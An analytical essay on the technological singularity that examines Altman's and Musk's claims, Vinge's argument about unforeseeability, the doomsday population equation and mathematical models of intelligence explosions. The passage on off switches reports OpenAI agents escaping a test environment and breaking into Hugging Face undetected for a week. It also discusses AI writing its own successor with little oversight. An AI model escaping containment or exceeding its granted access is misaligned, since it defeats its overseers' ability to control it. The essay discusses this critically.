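The claim does worse as a statement about foresight, because the essay is full of forecasts. Altman expected 2026 to bring systems that could work out novel insights, and thought 2027 might bring robots that could do tasks in the real world. The 2026 forecast came true. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. If humanity had already passed a limit of foresight in June 2025, Altman could still forecast more than a year ahead. The robot forecast remains open, and is more cautious than the version in The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, which has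 such robots becoming commonplace by 2027.

If the sentence is read as a claim about a point of no return, no one could have confirmed it in 2025, for the same reason that the woman inside the shell could not confirm her position. A lasting worldwide halt to AI development would refute the claim. If development continues, the claim could still be false, because people may be able to stop and choose not to.

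Altman made a plainer claim in July 2026, when he said on the podcast *Relentless*, "We're now, like, in the singularity," as ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported. The Indian Express reported that he also said progress had no single defining moment and that this was a decisive period when the curve "can go one way or another". A traveller inside a black hole has no such choice. Altman may have meant that superintelligence was certain and only its control was undecided, since he went on to contrast AI authoritarianism with liberty, but even then the most important part of the outcome was still open.

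Asked whether the singularity had arrived, the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered, "No, and nor does Altman" (TechCentral, *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, 2026). Russell doubted that Altman believed his own claim because Altman's forecasts put the necessary capabilities years away.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had also objected, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, that the 2025 essay tried to persuade readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be. The black hole analogy supports him on this point, because the traveller cannot infer from her smooth crossing what will follow.

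### Musk and superintelligence

Elon Musk has made the claim more often. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus traced similar remarks by Musk back to 2017 and cited another from 2025. In January 2026 Musk posted that humanity had entered the Singularity and that 2026 was its year (Fair Observer, 2026). On 22 July he posted again, "We are in the Singularity" (reproduced in Shivam, *AI singularity explained*). None of these posts contained a testable claim.

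Musk's post of 22 November 2026, a reply to a comment about the Riemann hypothesis, was more specific: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity" (quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'*). El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) noted that he named no model and gave no specific evidence. Readers can still test his claim against Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which covers nearly all intellectual work. The proof is strong evidence only for mathematics, and the claim would be false if the best model clearly fell short of leading experts in a few important fields.

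Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied with such failures from the physical world. He said there were still no cars that could drive themselves in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and no robots that could match an untrained eight-year-old. Other users objected that the teenager also had 17 years of experience, and that self-driving cars with superhuman ability were already carrying passengers, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). Even if LeCun was right about the machines, driving is not clearly intellectual work, so his examples don't refute Musk on Bostrom's definition. They would count against Musk's claim on a broader definition that included physical skill.

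### What would settle it

The psychologist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the term, and tested several definitions. He thought that people could still see ahead, that they had not merged with machines as Kurzweil expected, and that AI was nowhere near Good's ultraintelligent machine. He also had a list of ten tasks that an AI as good as the best humans ought to manage, and by his count in July 2026 existing systems could do at most two. The tasks include writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. The list makes the disagreement testable, though he made his count four months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

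Marcus argued that people could still switch the systems off, and that greed was the main reason they didn't. This is relevant evidence against a point of no return, but an off switch helps only if someone knows when to use it. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to TechCentral, nobody intervened for a week because nobody knew. It also noted that the agents were pursuing a benchmark set by humans and had not built a successor. This was a failure of supervision that people later discovered, well short of a permanent loss of control.

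Self-improvement might offer a clearer test. Shivam called it a threshold that people can in principle check, because a system either builds its own successor or does not. Two South African experts who spoke to TechCentral accepted this test but reached different conclusions. Steven Boykey Sidley, a partner at an investment firm, concluded that the singularity had begun because he believed Claude would design and write its next version with human oversight "only at the edges". Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, disagreed.

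This is difficult partly because oversight comes in degrees. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that AI was slowly becoming the main means of improving AI, but that people had always used tools to make better tools, from flint to compilers. Anyone claiming that this threshold has been crossed would have to state how much of the work the machines must do to cross it.

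The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubted that anyone could recognise the moment while living through it. He told Live Science that the way ahead looks impossibly steep and the past looks flat from any point on an exponential curve, so the feeling of having reached a critical point is not evidence of one. Altman had used the same image a year earlier to reassure readers that progress was one smooth curve.

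The mathematics supports Seth's warning and weakens the case for Altman's horizon. If a quantity doubles every year, then in any year it is 1,024 times its size ten years earlier and 1/1,024 of its size ten years later. The curve therefore looks the same every year when it is redrawn to the current scale. No date on such a curve would stand out even in hindsight, which is when Seth expected people to identify the singularity. Historians could find a special date only if the curve changed, for instance if the doubling time suddenly fell from a year to a month.

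## The argument that nobody can foresee the world after superintelligence

Nothing in black-hole physics implies a wall across the future, so the case for one depends on an argument about minds. Vinge made this argument piecemeal, in essays, talks and interviews, and never set it out in steps. It can be reconstructed like this:

1. Minds much more intelligent than ours will come into existence and drive events.
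2. No mind can model another that is much more intelligent than itself.
3. Nobody can foresee events without modelling the minds that drive them.
4. So nobody living before such minds exist can foresee what happens afterwards.

Vinge left step 3 unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. He put the conclusion most strongly in *Wired* in 1995, when he told the editor Kevin Kelly that people use the word "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point" (passage reproduced by Elon University).

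### Goldfish and dogs

Vinge supported step 2 mostly with comparisons to animals. In 1993 he wrote that he had only analogies for what would happen a month or two after the first superhuman machine, and he chose the rise of humankind. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each change on living creatures. People can test changes in their heads, thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines that ran such tests faster still would differ from us as much as we differ from the lower animals.

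His later comparison with a goldfish makes the point more clearly. A goldfish can't guess where its owner will go on holiday. It lacks the concept of a holiday as well as the information, so it couldn't even consider the correct forecast.

Vinge distinguished two ways for a mind to be superhuman. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-equivalent mind running faster. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. In three weeks of the masters' time, the prisoner would have more than 57,000 years to think. A strongly superhuman mind would differ in more than speed. Vinge found it hard to say how, but asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours, but the dog would still have only a dog's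 intelligence.

Step 2 requires strong superhumanity. We know roughly what a very fast human would be like because we know what humans are like, even if we couldn't guess the plans such a person would make in 57,000 years. Vinge therefore thought the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity. His essay describes an "opaque wall", but it also makes several forecasts about what lies behind it. Strongly superhuman minds would communicate at many speeds, some far faster than speech. They might copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem.

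### The objections of 1998

In 1998, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept of the Singularity, and 13 did. Vinge was used to audiences who doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a person. These commentators mostly accepted that it was possible, and they most often objected to his claim that nobody can foresee the world after superintelligence.

The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned whether superhuman minds would drive events. He defined a "dominant" AI as one that seizes control of every area in which people care about being dominant. High intelligence doesn't always bring the desire or ability to do this, and he gave the example of Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. Humans and bacteria both arguably dominate the Earth, each in their own niche, and superhuman machines might want a niche that people hardly use. Parts of human life would then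 stay as predictable as they are now. Vinge found this plausible and suggested that the machines might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster, but he worried that second-rate superhumans might stay behind on Earth. Nielsen's objection narrows the argument but doesn't refute it, because most of the future would still be hard to foresee even if unpredictable minds controlled only science and weapons.

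Hanson's own comment addressed the goldfish comparison, which assumes that all minds fall on one scale of intelligence and that each understands nothing far above its own level. Hanson thought the important difference was between minds that can handle abstract ideas in general and those that can't. Goldfish don't understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding. Humans acquired this ability with language. He argued that even some very stupid computer programs can take in almost anything that people explain in enough detail. In *Incomprehensible Minds*, a message from July 1998, he had already suggested using the sciences of mind to imagine a wide range of possible minds, then working out when people would be able to build each kind and which kinds competition would favour.

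Damien Sullivan, another contributor, went further. He believed no superhuman mind could do anything a broad-minded human couldn't understand, given time and data, because a patient person can carry out any computation one step at a time. Forecasters, however, have limited time. A message to the Extropian list that July compared human understanding of a superintelligence to using an old computer chip to break codes that a much newer chip changes every day. The old chip might eventually find the right key, but by then the key would be out of date.

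Hanson's argument is strong against the claim that we can understand nothing about a greater mind. It is weaker on prediction, because we can understand what sort of thing a mind is without knowing what it will do next. Economists, for example, know a good deal about traders and still can't predict next month's share prices. Hanson himself expected our vision to fade with distance into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", with no sharp horizon.

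Other objections concern step 3, which assumes that a forecaster must be able to model the minds in charge. Bostrom thought knowing their goals might be enough. If several superintelligences competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. He also expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, because more matter and energy would be useful for almost any purpose. Its makers would choose its values unless they made a serious mistake, and it would have no reason to change the most fundamental ones. One could therefore list the values that influential people were likely to hold at the time and ask what world would best satisfy each. Bostrom expected history to settle on one of these "tracks" and follow it to the end.

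A forecaster then no longer has to follow the superintelligence's reasoning but does have to know its goals, which is also hard. The exception for serious mistakes may turn out to be the usual case. Bostrom also admitted that knowing a goal might not reveal much. Someone who knew that a superintelligence would maximise pleasure might still be unable to work out what arrangement of matter would do it, or imagine what life would then feel like.

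Nielsen's other argument doesn't require any knowledge of goals. He argued that we should call an event unpredictable only if we have no reason to think one outcome more likely than another. By that standard, the 1996 American presidential election was fairly predictable, because well-informed people could give Bill Clinton a very high probability of beating Bob Dole. Forecasters can also rule out some futures, because physical limits would apply to a superintelligence too. Nielsen mentioned the speed of light and the impossibility of copying unknown quantum states. Two groups of physicists proved the second limit in 1982 from facts known since the 1920s, which suggests that more such limits remain to be derived.

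Mathematics also sets limits. Nielsen's example was Succinct Circuit Value, the task of computing the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. A description that labels each component with 300 binary digits can specify up to 2³⁰⁰ components, or about 10⁹⁰, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer program can solve every case of this problem efficiently, no matter how intelligent its author is.

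Some limits on forecasting would apply even to a superintelligence. The research group AI Impacts uses the example of a pinball bouncing between round discs. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold at each bounce, so after twelve bounces it is 5¹², or about 244 million, times as large. By then, an error the width of an atom has grown to about the width of a disc. People can therefore know now that a superintelligence could not predict the ball's path much further than that.

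Nielsen conceded that such limits may not be the most interesting facts about the future. He was not sure how much anyone could say about social, political and economic institutions, which people already forecast badly.

Hal Finney, a programmer, used Vinge's comparison with animals to argue against him in a public debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Insects probably understand nothing, Finney wrote, but evolution has built a rough model of the world into them, and it works quite well on humans. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people with nets. Fleas, lice and cockroaches live off us very successfully. By the same comparison, people might correctly predict the few aspects of a superintelligence that mattered most to them. Finney's examples also show how crude such a model would be, since a cockroach's instincts prepare it for a descending shoe but not for a new insecticide.

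Two further objections concern the conclusion's effects. Bostrom pointed out that if we could know nothing about the world after the Singularity, we would have no reason to try to bring about a good one, because we couldn't tell which present actions would help. Sandberg complained that people end inquiry by saying that nobody can predict anything, much as believers do by saying that it is the will of God. Broderick and Hanson both quoted this earlier remark in their comments for the symposium, while Sandberg's own comment was about how technology spreads. Hanson added that many of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried to analyse the world after the Singularity, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans.

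Neither effect proves the conclusion false, since a true claim can be discouraging. Bostrom's point does show that few people act as if they believed the conclusion, and Vinge himself did not. In the 1993 essay he compared the Singularity to an avalanche, which small things can set off. He said that people could set the initial conditions and so make the outcome less harmful, though he doubted they would know which actions would do this.

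### Vinge's reply

Replying to the commentators, Vinge kept the strong claim as an intuition but defended only his milder claim, that progress would become less understandable, as "still very credible". He told Hanson that he had no "killer argument" against the view that human-level minds could understand higher ones in a general way, and that he had come to find such a view more plausible over the previous five or ten years.

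He even described a superhuman mind that people could imagine fairly well. The conscious part of a human mind is probably small compared with the unconscious part. A superhuman might have a conscious part no deeper than ours but draw on a vastly larger unconscious when making decisions. It would seem to us like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

Vinge also explained that by "singularity" he had meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and "some more complicated description is necessary". This is a much weaker claim than "completely unknowable", since it allows that the world beyond that point can be described. He added that if the transition was slow, speculating about superhumans would be a matter of life and death. Hanson wrote in the open debate that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, though Vinge for some reason still liked the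 word. Hanson then turned to the question of speed.

Yudkowsky's view also shifted. In his symposium comment, he had answered the question of what life would be like after the Singularity with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. His follow-up in *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998), offered what he called educated guesses. He listed reasons why superintelligences might leave humanity alone and graded how likely each was. For example, he thought it moderately probable that they would find a way out of our universe and leave, but not plausible that our world was already the ultimate good.

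### Predicting the result but not the moves

Yudkowsky later kept only a limited form of step 2 and rejected step 3. In his view, people can't predict exactly what a much more intelligent mind will do, but they can sometimes predict what its actions will achieve. This is usually called Vingean uncertainty. According to the article *Vingean uncertainty* on Arbital, a reference site Yudkowsky wrote for, we become less confident about the exact actions of a sufficiently intelligent program and more confident about their final outcome.

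The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997 (University at Buffalo, *Chess and Informatics*). Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making the same moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* concludes that anyone who writes a superhuman chess program cannot predict its exact moves without a machine's help. Deep Blue's programmers could not have played its games themselves, but they knew it would try to win.

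Chess ratings put numbers on the two kinds of prediction. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the standard formula gives the stronger player an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A 200-point lead raises the stronger player's expected score to about 0.76, and a 400-point lead raises it to about 0.91. At 800 points it is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99, so the stronger player will lose at most about one game in a hundred.

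Suppose the weaker player can guess each of the stronger player's moves correctly half the time. In a game of forty moves, the chance of guessing all of them is one in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The weaker player can be about 99 per cent sure of not winning, but has practically no chance of predicting every move.

The confidence comes from knowing how the opponent chooses moves. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* contrasts this with an opponent who picks at random among moves that look reasonable. Each move might be as hard to guess as a champion's, but we would have no reason to expect the moves to turn out surprisingly good, so the result would be uncertain too.

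Vinge had made a prediction of this type in 1993. He had little doubt that the fast-thinking prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that would also set him free. He did not say what the advice would be, and his argument didn't depend on the details.

The chess example makes prediction look easier than it would be with a superintelligence. A chess player knows that the opponent wants to win. If the opponent were a coach who wanted to lose to a child, the same gap in skill would make the opposite result nearly certain. Chess also has only three possible results, all of which happen on the board. As Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* observes, a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do in the game, but knows that it won't upset the board. A superintelligence in the real world might have no such boundary. The figure of 0.99 also comes from a system that people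 have checked against many thousands of games, while nobody has a record of how superintelligences behave.

Predicting the outcome may also do little to help the loser, because a player who knows only that they will be checkmated doesn't know which square to defend.

### Four meanings of "unforeseeable"

Vinge and his critics often disagreed because they meant different things by "unforeseeable" and "unknowable". The words have at least four possible meanings here, and the arguments support some of them much more strongly than others.

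| Meaning | In the chess game | Support from the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| No detail: nobody can name the particular actions or inventions | The weaker player can't list the moves | Strong |
| No probabilities: nobody has reason to think one outcome likelier than another | False, because the stronger player will probably win | Weak |
| No understanding even when told: people couldn't follow an explanation | Often false, because a champion can explain a move afterwards | Unsettled |
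| No influence: nothing people do beforehand affects the outcome | False, because the players can choose the stakes or refuse to play | Weak |

The first meaning is the least controversial, and it isn't unique to superintelligence. The July 1998 message about the old chip also pointed out that people in 1798 couldn't predict what 1898 would be like. With superintelligence, predictions would probably lose detail sooner and lose more of it.

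To show that nobody can assign probabilities, Vinge would have to rule out every kind of indirect knowledge, including physical limits, mathematical proofs, the pressure of competition and the goals that designers give their machines, which he did not try to do. Probabilities based on such knowledge might still be poor. Two careful people could disagree widely about whether a superintelligence would treat humans well, and there would be no past cases to show who was right.

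The goldfish comparison is about the third meaning. Hanson gave good reasons to think that people could follow an explanation in outline, citing how much researchers had learned about quantum computers within a few years of taking them seriously. But an outline may not be enough, and no individual could finish an explanation that took ten thousand years to read, even if every line made sense. Vinge had only an intuition to support his view, but nobody can test Hanson's either until there is a strongly superhuman mind to do the explaining. This meaning is also independent of prediction, since meteorologists can explain a past storm that they couldn't have forecast a month earlier.

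People can influence an outcome without being able to steer it. Whoever builds the first superintelligence will affect what follows, perhaps more than anyone in history, but they can steer toward a good outcome only if they have some idea which choices lead to it. Anyone who accepts the second meaning must therefore give up on steering, though not on influence. Bostrom's objection about planning applies to that position.

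### Vinge's forecasts in late 2026

The forecasts that can be checked so far are about the period before the Singularity, so they test Vinge's judgement about technology but not his argument about what comes after the Singularity.

In the abstract of his 1993 essay, Vinge predicted that within thirty years, by March 2023, people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence. No machine had superhuman general intelligence by then, though the methods already in use may turn out to be the means he predicted.

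Vinge forecast that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, which leaves four years. The forecast looks good after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though people dispute whether superintelligence is already here. Vinge also wrote of computers that were "awake" as well as superhumanly intelligent, and a mathematical proof can't show that a computer is awake.

Other people's predictions were worse. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In *Excerpts from The Spike*, Broderick (2001) recorded that the writer Dan Clemmensen expected the Singularity before 1 May 2006, and that some enthusiasts had formed a "2014 Club", which, according to Vinge, had settled on 13 May.

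Vinge listed several symptoms of the approaching Singularity. He expected the idea itself to become commonplace, which has happened, as the claims by Altman and Musk show. Another symptom was that machines would take over higher and higher levels of work. The coding agents at Anthropic show that this is well advanced in software. He also expected radical ideas to spread faster, but he gave no way to measure this and admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

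The clearest failure so far is his forecast of true technological unemployment. In 1993 he thought it was already beginning, and in his 1998 reply he specified that it would have to be persistent and more than a shift of jobs between sectors. In late 2026 most people who wanted work still had it, and economists were arguing over whether AI was making it harder for young people to find jobs.

His best forecast came in the 1998 reply, where he described how the Singularity might fail to happen. Software might improve only with the logarithm of hardware, so that each tenfold improvement in computers added the same fixed amount to what programs could do. Large projects would keep failing because they were too complex. He admitted that he had no measure of what programs could do, so nobody could test the formula, but he suggested watching how programmers worked. If they went on engineering software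 in the traditional, deterministic way, he would bet against the Singularity. If they turned to unpredictable methods closer to biology, it was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms.

Fifteen years from 1998 was 2013. In 2012 a neural network, a program loosely modelled on the brain, easily beat older methods in a leading image-recognition contest, and today's leading AI systems are also neural networks. Their makers train them instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and often can't predict what they will do.

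Vinge was less accurate about which route to superhuman intelligence would lead. In 1993 he thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. Since then, machines have improved far more than brains. But he defined amplification broadly enough to include a person with a doctorate working at a good computer, so a mathematician who proves a theorem with an AI model would also count.

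## Whether growth can reach infinity in a finite time

Vinge denied that anything had to become infinite at his Singularity. Other writers use the word for a finite-time singularity, where population, wealth or machine ability reaches infinity at a particular date. Such a singularity follows from an equation for growth, so anyone can check which assumptions produce it, and it doesn't depend on horizons or on what people can understand.

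### From exponential to vertical

Let A be the quantity that grows, such as the ability of AI systems on some numerical scale. Economists who model feedback often write

dA/dt = kA^r

The left-hand side is the speed of growth, k is a positive constant, and r measures how strongly A feeds back into its own growth. If r = 0, A grows by the same amount every year. If r = 1, the speed is proportional to A, so A grows by the same percentage every year. This exponential growth eventually passes every level but is finite on every date. If r is greater than 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate rises as A rises.

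The easiest such case to solve is r = 2. Dividing both sides by A² and multiplying by dt gives

dA/A² = k dt

If A has the value A₀ at time 0, integrating from then until time t gives

1/A₀ − 1/A = kt

As time passes, 1/A therefore falls along a straight line, and it hits zero at the time t* = 1/(kA₀). Rearranging gives

A = 1/(k(t* − t))

This curve is a hyperbola, in which A is inversely proportional to the time left before t*. Suppose A starts at 1 and initially grows at 5 per cent a year, so that k = 0.05 and t* is 20 years. A reaches 2 after 10 years, 4 after 15 and 8 after 17.5. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and A passes every finite level before year 20. An exponential with the same starting value and initial growth rate reaches only 2.7 by year 20. The formula gives −20 for year 21, which makes no sense as a measure of ability.

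Every r above 1 produces a singular date, but the date may be too distant to matter to anyone alive today. With the same start, it comes after 1/(k(r − 1)) years, which is 200 years if r = 1.1 and 2,000 years if r = 1.01.

### The doomsday equation

The best-known test case is the growth of the human population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with a contrast between people and other animals. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so each fly does worse as their number rises, and the population levels off. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might make each person better at surviving and raising children. The three researchers, who worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people. They fitted their equation to 24 estimates of world population,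 from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The formula corresponds to r = 2.01 in the growth equation above, almost exactly the case with the simple solution. It typically missed the estimates by about 7 per cent. It predicts an infinite population at t = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. That is mid-November 2026, and the paper's title names Friday 13 November, von Foerster's birthday.

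The paper was partly a joke. Its authors ran the formula backwards and found that a lone "Adam" would have lived 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They also seriously argued for a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism that would hold the population steady by roughly halving the birth rate. As *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) points out, they did not mean that the population could become infinite.

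They defended the date as a modest extrapolation because it lay only 4 per cent beyond their last data point. But that is 4 per cent of two thousand years of calendar time, and over the extrapolated period their projected population rose from about 3 billion to infinity.

The world had about 8.3 billion people on November 13, 2026, according to a figure published a month earlier in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) had projected 8.2 billion for July, whereas the formula gives about 480 billion for the middle of the year. Researchers marked the date in Vienna with a "Doomsday Conference" that included superintelligent computers on its agenda, according to the Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026).

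The formula had looked good for a surprisingly long time. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* says global population growth peaked at about 2.3 per cent a year in 1963. The formula needed only about 1.6 per cent that year, so the real population ran ahead of it. After that the real rate fell, while the rate the formula needed rose to 3 per cent by 1994. Even so, in 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", listed in his *Papers on World Population*. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, put the population ahead of the curve as late as 1994, while IBTimes UK has it falling behind around 1993. By either account, people who watched only the total population would have noticed the change about thirty years after the growth rate peaked.

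The feedback was weaker than the 1960 paper assumed. The economic demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that the population had grown because fewer children died. Death rates can fall only so far, and once most children survive, parents tend to have fewer of them. The formula also exceeded a biological limit, which anyone could have worked out in advance. In November 2025, a year before the predicted date, it required the population to double in about six months, less than the length of a pregnancy.

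### Where the curve held

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko tested the formula against population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/N instead of N, because a hyperbola then becomes a straight line falling to zero, and any departure from it is easy to see. The line is straight only from about 1700 to 2000. In the earliest millennia, growth was roughly exponential and so slow that the population took about 2,800 years to multiply by 2.7. Growth then sped up gradually until 1700, after which it was much faster. The 1960 paper had therefore fitted one curve to two thousand years of data, although a hyperbola that steep fits only the last three hundred. Extrapolating from those three centuries gives a singularity in 2030, close to the original date.

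Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. As evidence, he shows that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose in proportion to the population from 1700 to 2000. The correlation fits his explanation but doesn't prove it, since better technology could have increased both.

Yakovenko's account of how hyperbolic growth ends bears more directly on self-improving machines. When a population grows hyperbolically, the time it needs to multiply by 2.7 at its current rate equals the time left before the singularity. With a singularity in 2030, this growth time was 300 years in 1730 and would have been 30 years in 2000. Yakovenko argues that it can't shrink far below a human lifespan, because the growth consists of human lives. After 2000, his plotted growth times bend away from the straight line that would reach zero in 2030, and in his fit they never drop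 below 64 years.

Yakovenko also makes a much less convincing forecast. To round off the curve, he chose a formula nearly symmetrical around 2030, which turns the singularity into a peak of 8.23 billion people then, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. Nothing in the data up to 2023 requires this symmetry. The United Nations expects growth to continue until the mid-2080s, to about 10.3 billion. Its projection for July 2026, 8.30 billion according to StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), is already above Yakovenko's peak, though he used World Bank figures that run slightly lower.

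In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette estimated a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years, from both population and economic output, but found that the curve had already begun to round off. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) also finds that the doomsday equation describes most of the industrial era well, but that population departed from it within the last six decades.

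Such departures can be expected on mathematical grounds. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the hyperbola from a more general model by assuming that a feedback term stays small. That term grows with the population, so the assumption that justifies the hyperbola fails as the singular date approaches, before the curve reaches infinity.

### Faster than exponential but never infinite

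The same growth equation appears in models of AI that improves itself. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how it comes out of a standard economic model of research,

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

where L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The number β is above zero, because ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, this equation doesn't even give exponential growth.

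Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that A measures how efficiently they use computing power. A fixed stock of computers, C, can then do the work of CA researchers. Replacing L with CA gives dA/dt = kA^r, with r = 1 + λ − β. A singularity follows if λ is greater than β, that is, if the gain from extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of the problems. Only measurements can show whether it does. Ord also remarks that this is really a model of a labour explosion, since it multiplies workers without making them more intelligent.

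His main objection to such models is that they assume a power of A. He replaces it with any function f(A) that stays positive, so that dA/dt = f(A). Climbing a small distance dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from A₀ to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A)

If the total is finite, A has a singularity. The total is 1/A₀ for f(A) = A², as before, and infinite for f(A) = A.

The function f(A) = A log A lies between these cases. The percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral is still infinite, so A remains finite at every date and there is no singularity. The solution, A = A₀^(e^t), is doubly exponential. If A starts at 10, it reaches about 523 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and more than 10²⁰ after three.

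A curve that reaches infinity in a finite time can also be very flat. The solution of dA/dt = e^A does reach infinity, but if A is zero one year before that date, it is only about 9 an hour before and about 17 one second before. Whether a curve reaches infinity is therefore a poor guide to how fast it rises over any period people could observe.

Kurzweil preferred the equation without a singularity. Ord found that in a published 2003 discussion with Vinge and Moravec, Kurzweil called A log A more plausible than powers of A above 1. He reasoned that if A is the number of researchers, each might contribute in proportion to log A, because researchers help one another a little. He thought doubly exponential growth was already visible in the historical record, which matches his law of accelerating returns. He also wrote that "it is hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite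 world.

On its own, this middle case is fragile. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1 brings back the singularity, while a slight drag on research could slow growth to an exponential rate or less. The middle case is much more robust when the model includes the time each improvement takes.

### Rounds and generation time

In a differential equation, every improvement, however small, starts to help immediately, but real feedback comes in rounds. When a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the howl rises in steps of that length. Nobody hears the steps, and a smooth curve describes the howl well enough. In AI, one round may involve designing and training a new model, which can take months.

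Whether growth can reach infinity in a finite time depends partly on the length of the rounds. If A starts at 1 and grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², with time in years, it reaches infinity after exactly one year. If the improvement arrives once a year instead, A goes from 1 to 1 + 1² = 2 in the first year, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. A grows explosively but never becomes infinite. No other rule would change that, because only a finite number of year-long rounds fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount.

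Rounds can produce a singularity only if the generation time falls. Write Tₙ for the length of round n and ΔAₙ for the improvement it brings. Ord's theorem states that A reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if two conditions hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows beyond every limit.

If the lengths of the rounds have no finite total, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, and their improvements add up to a finite amount. If the improvements have a finite total, A stays below a ceiling however many rounds there are. If the lengths have a finite total and the improvements do not, infinitely many rounds finish before a certain date, and A passes every level by then.

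For a singularity to occur, the rounds must shrink towards zero quickly enough for their total length to be finite. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. One third plus one quarter is more than a half, and so is the sum of the next four terms, and of the eight after those. Larger improvements can't make up for this. Ord notes that there would be no singularity even if each of these rounds multiplied A by 2^A. If round n instead takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the total is finite, and adding as little as 1/n to A in each round is enough for a singularity.

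Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. Suppose each round takes a year and successive rounds multiply A by 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. A's doubling time keeps falling towards zero, while the generation time stays at one year. A falling doubling time therefore shows that growth is faster than exponential, but it doesn't indicate that a singularity is coming.

### Solomonoff's four years

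The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave the classic example in 1985, and Ord restates it in terms of rounds. Computing speeds had been doubling regularly, a version of Moore's Law. Suppose that a doubling takes two years, and that AI researchers running on these computers take over the work of making faster ones. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the second takes one year. The third takes six months, and so on. The total is

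2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings finish within four years, and the speed of the computers becomes infinite. Moravec later showed that this doesn't require speeds to rise exponentially. If machines of generation n were n² times as fast as the first, all the rounds together would still take a finite time, about 1.64 times as long as the first round. If they were only n times as fast, there would be no singularity.

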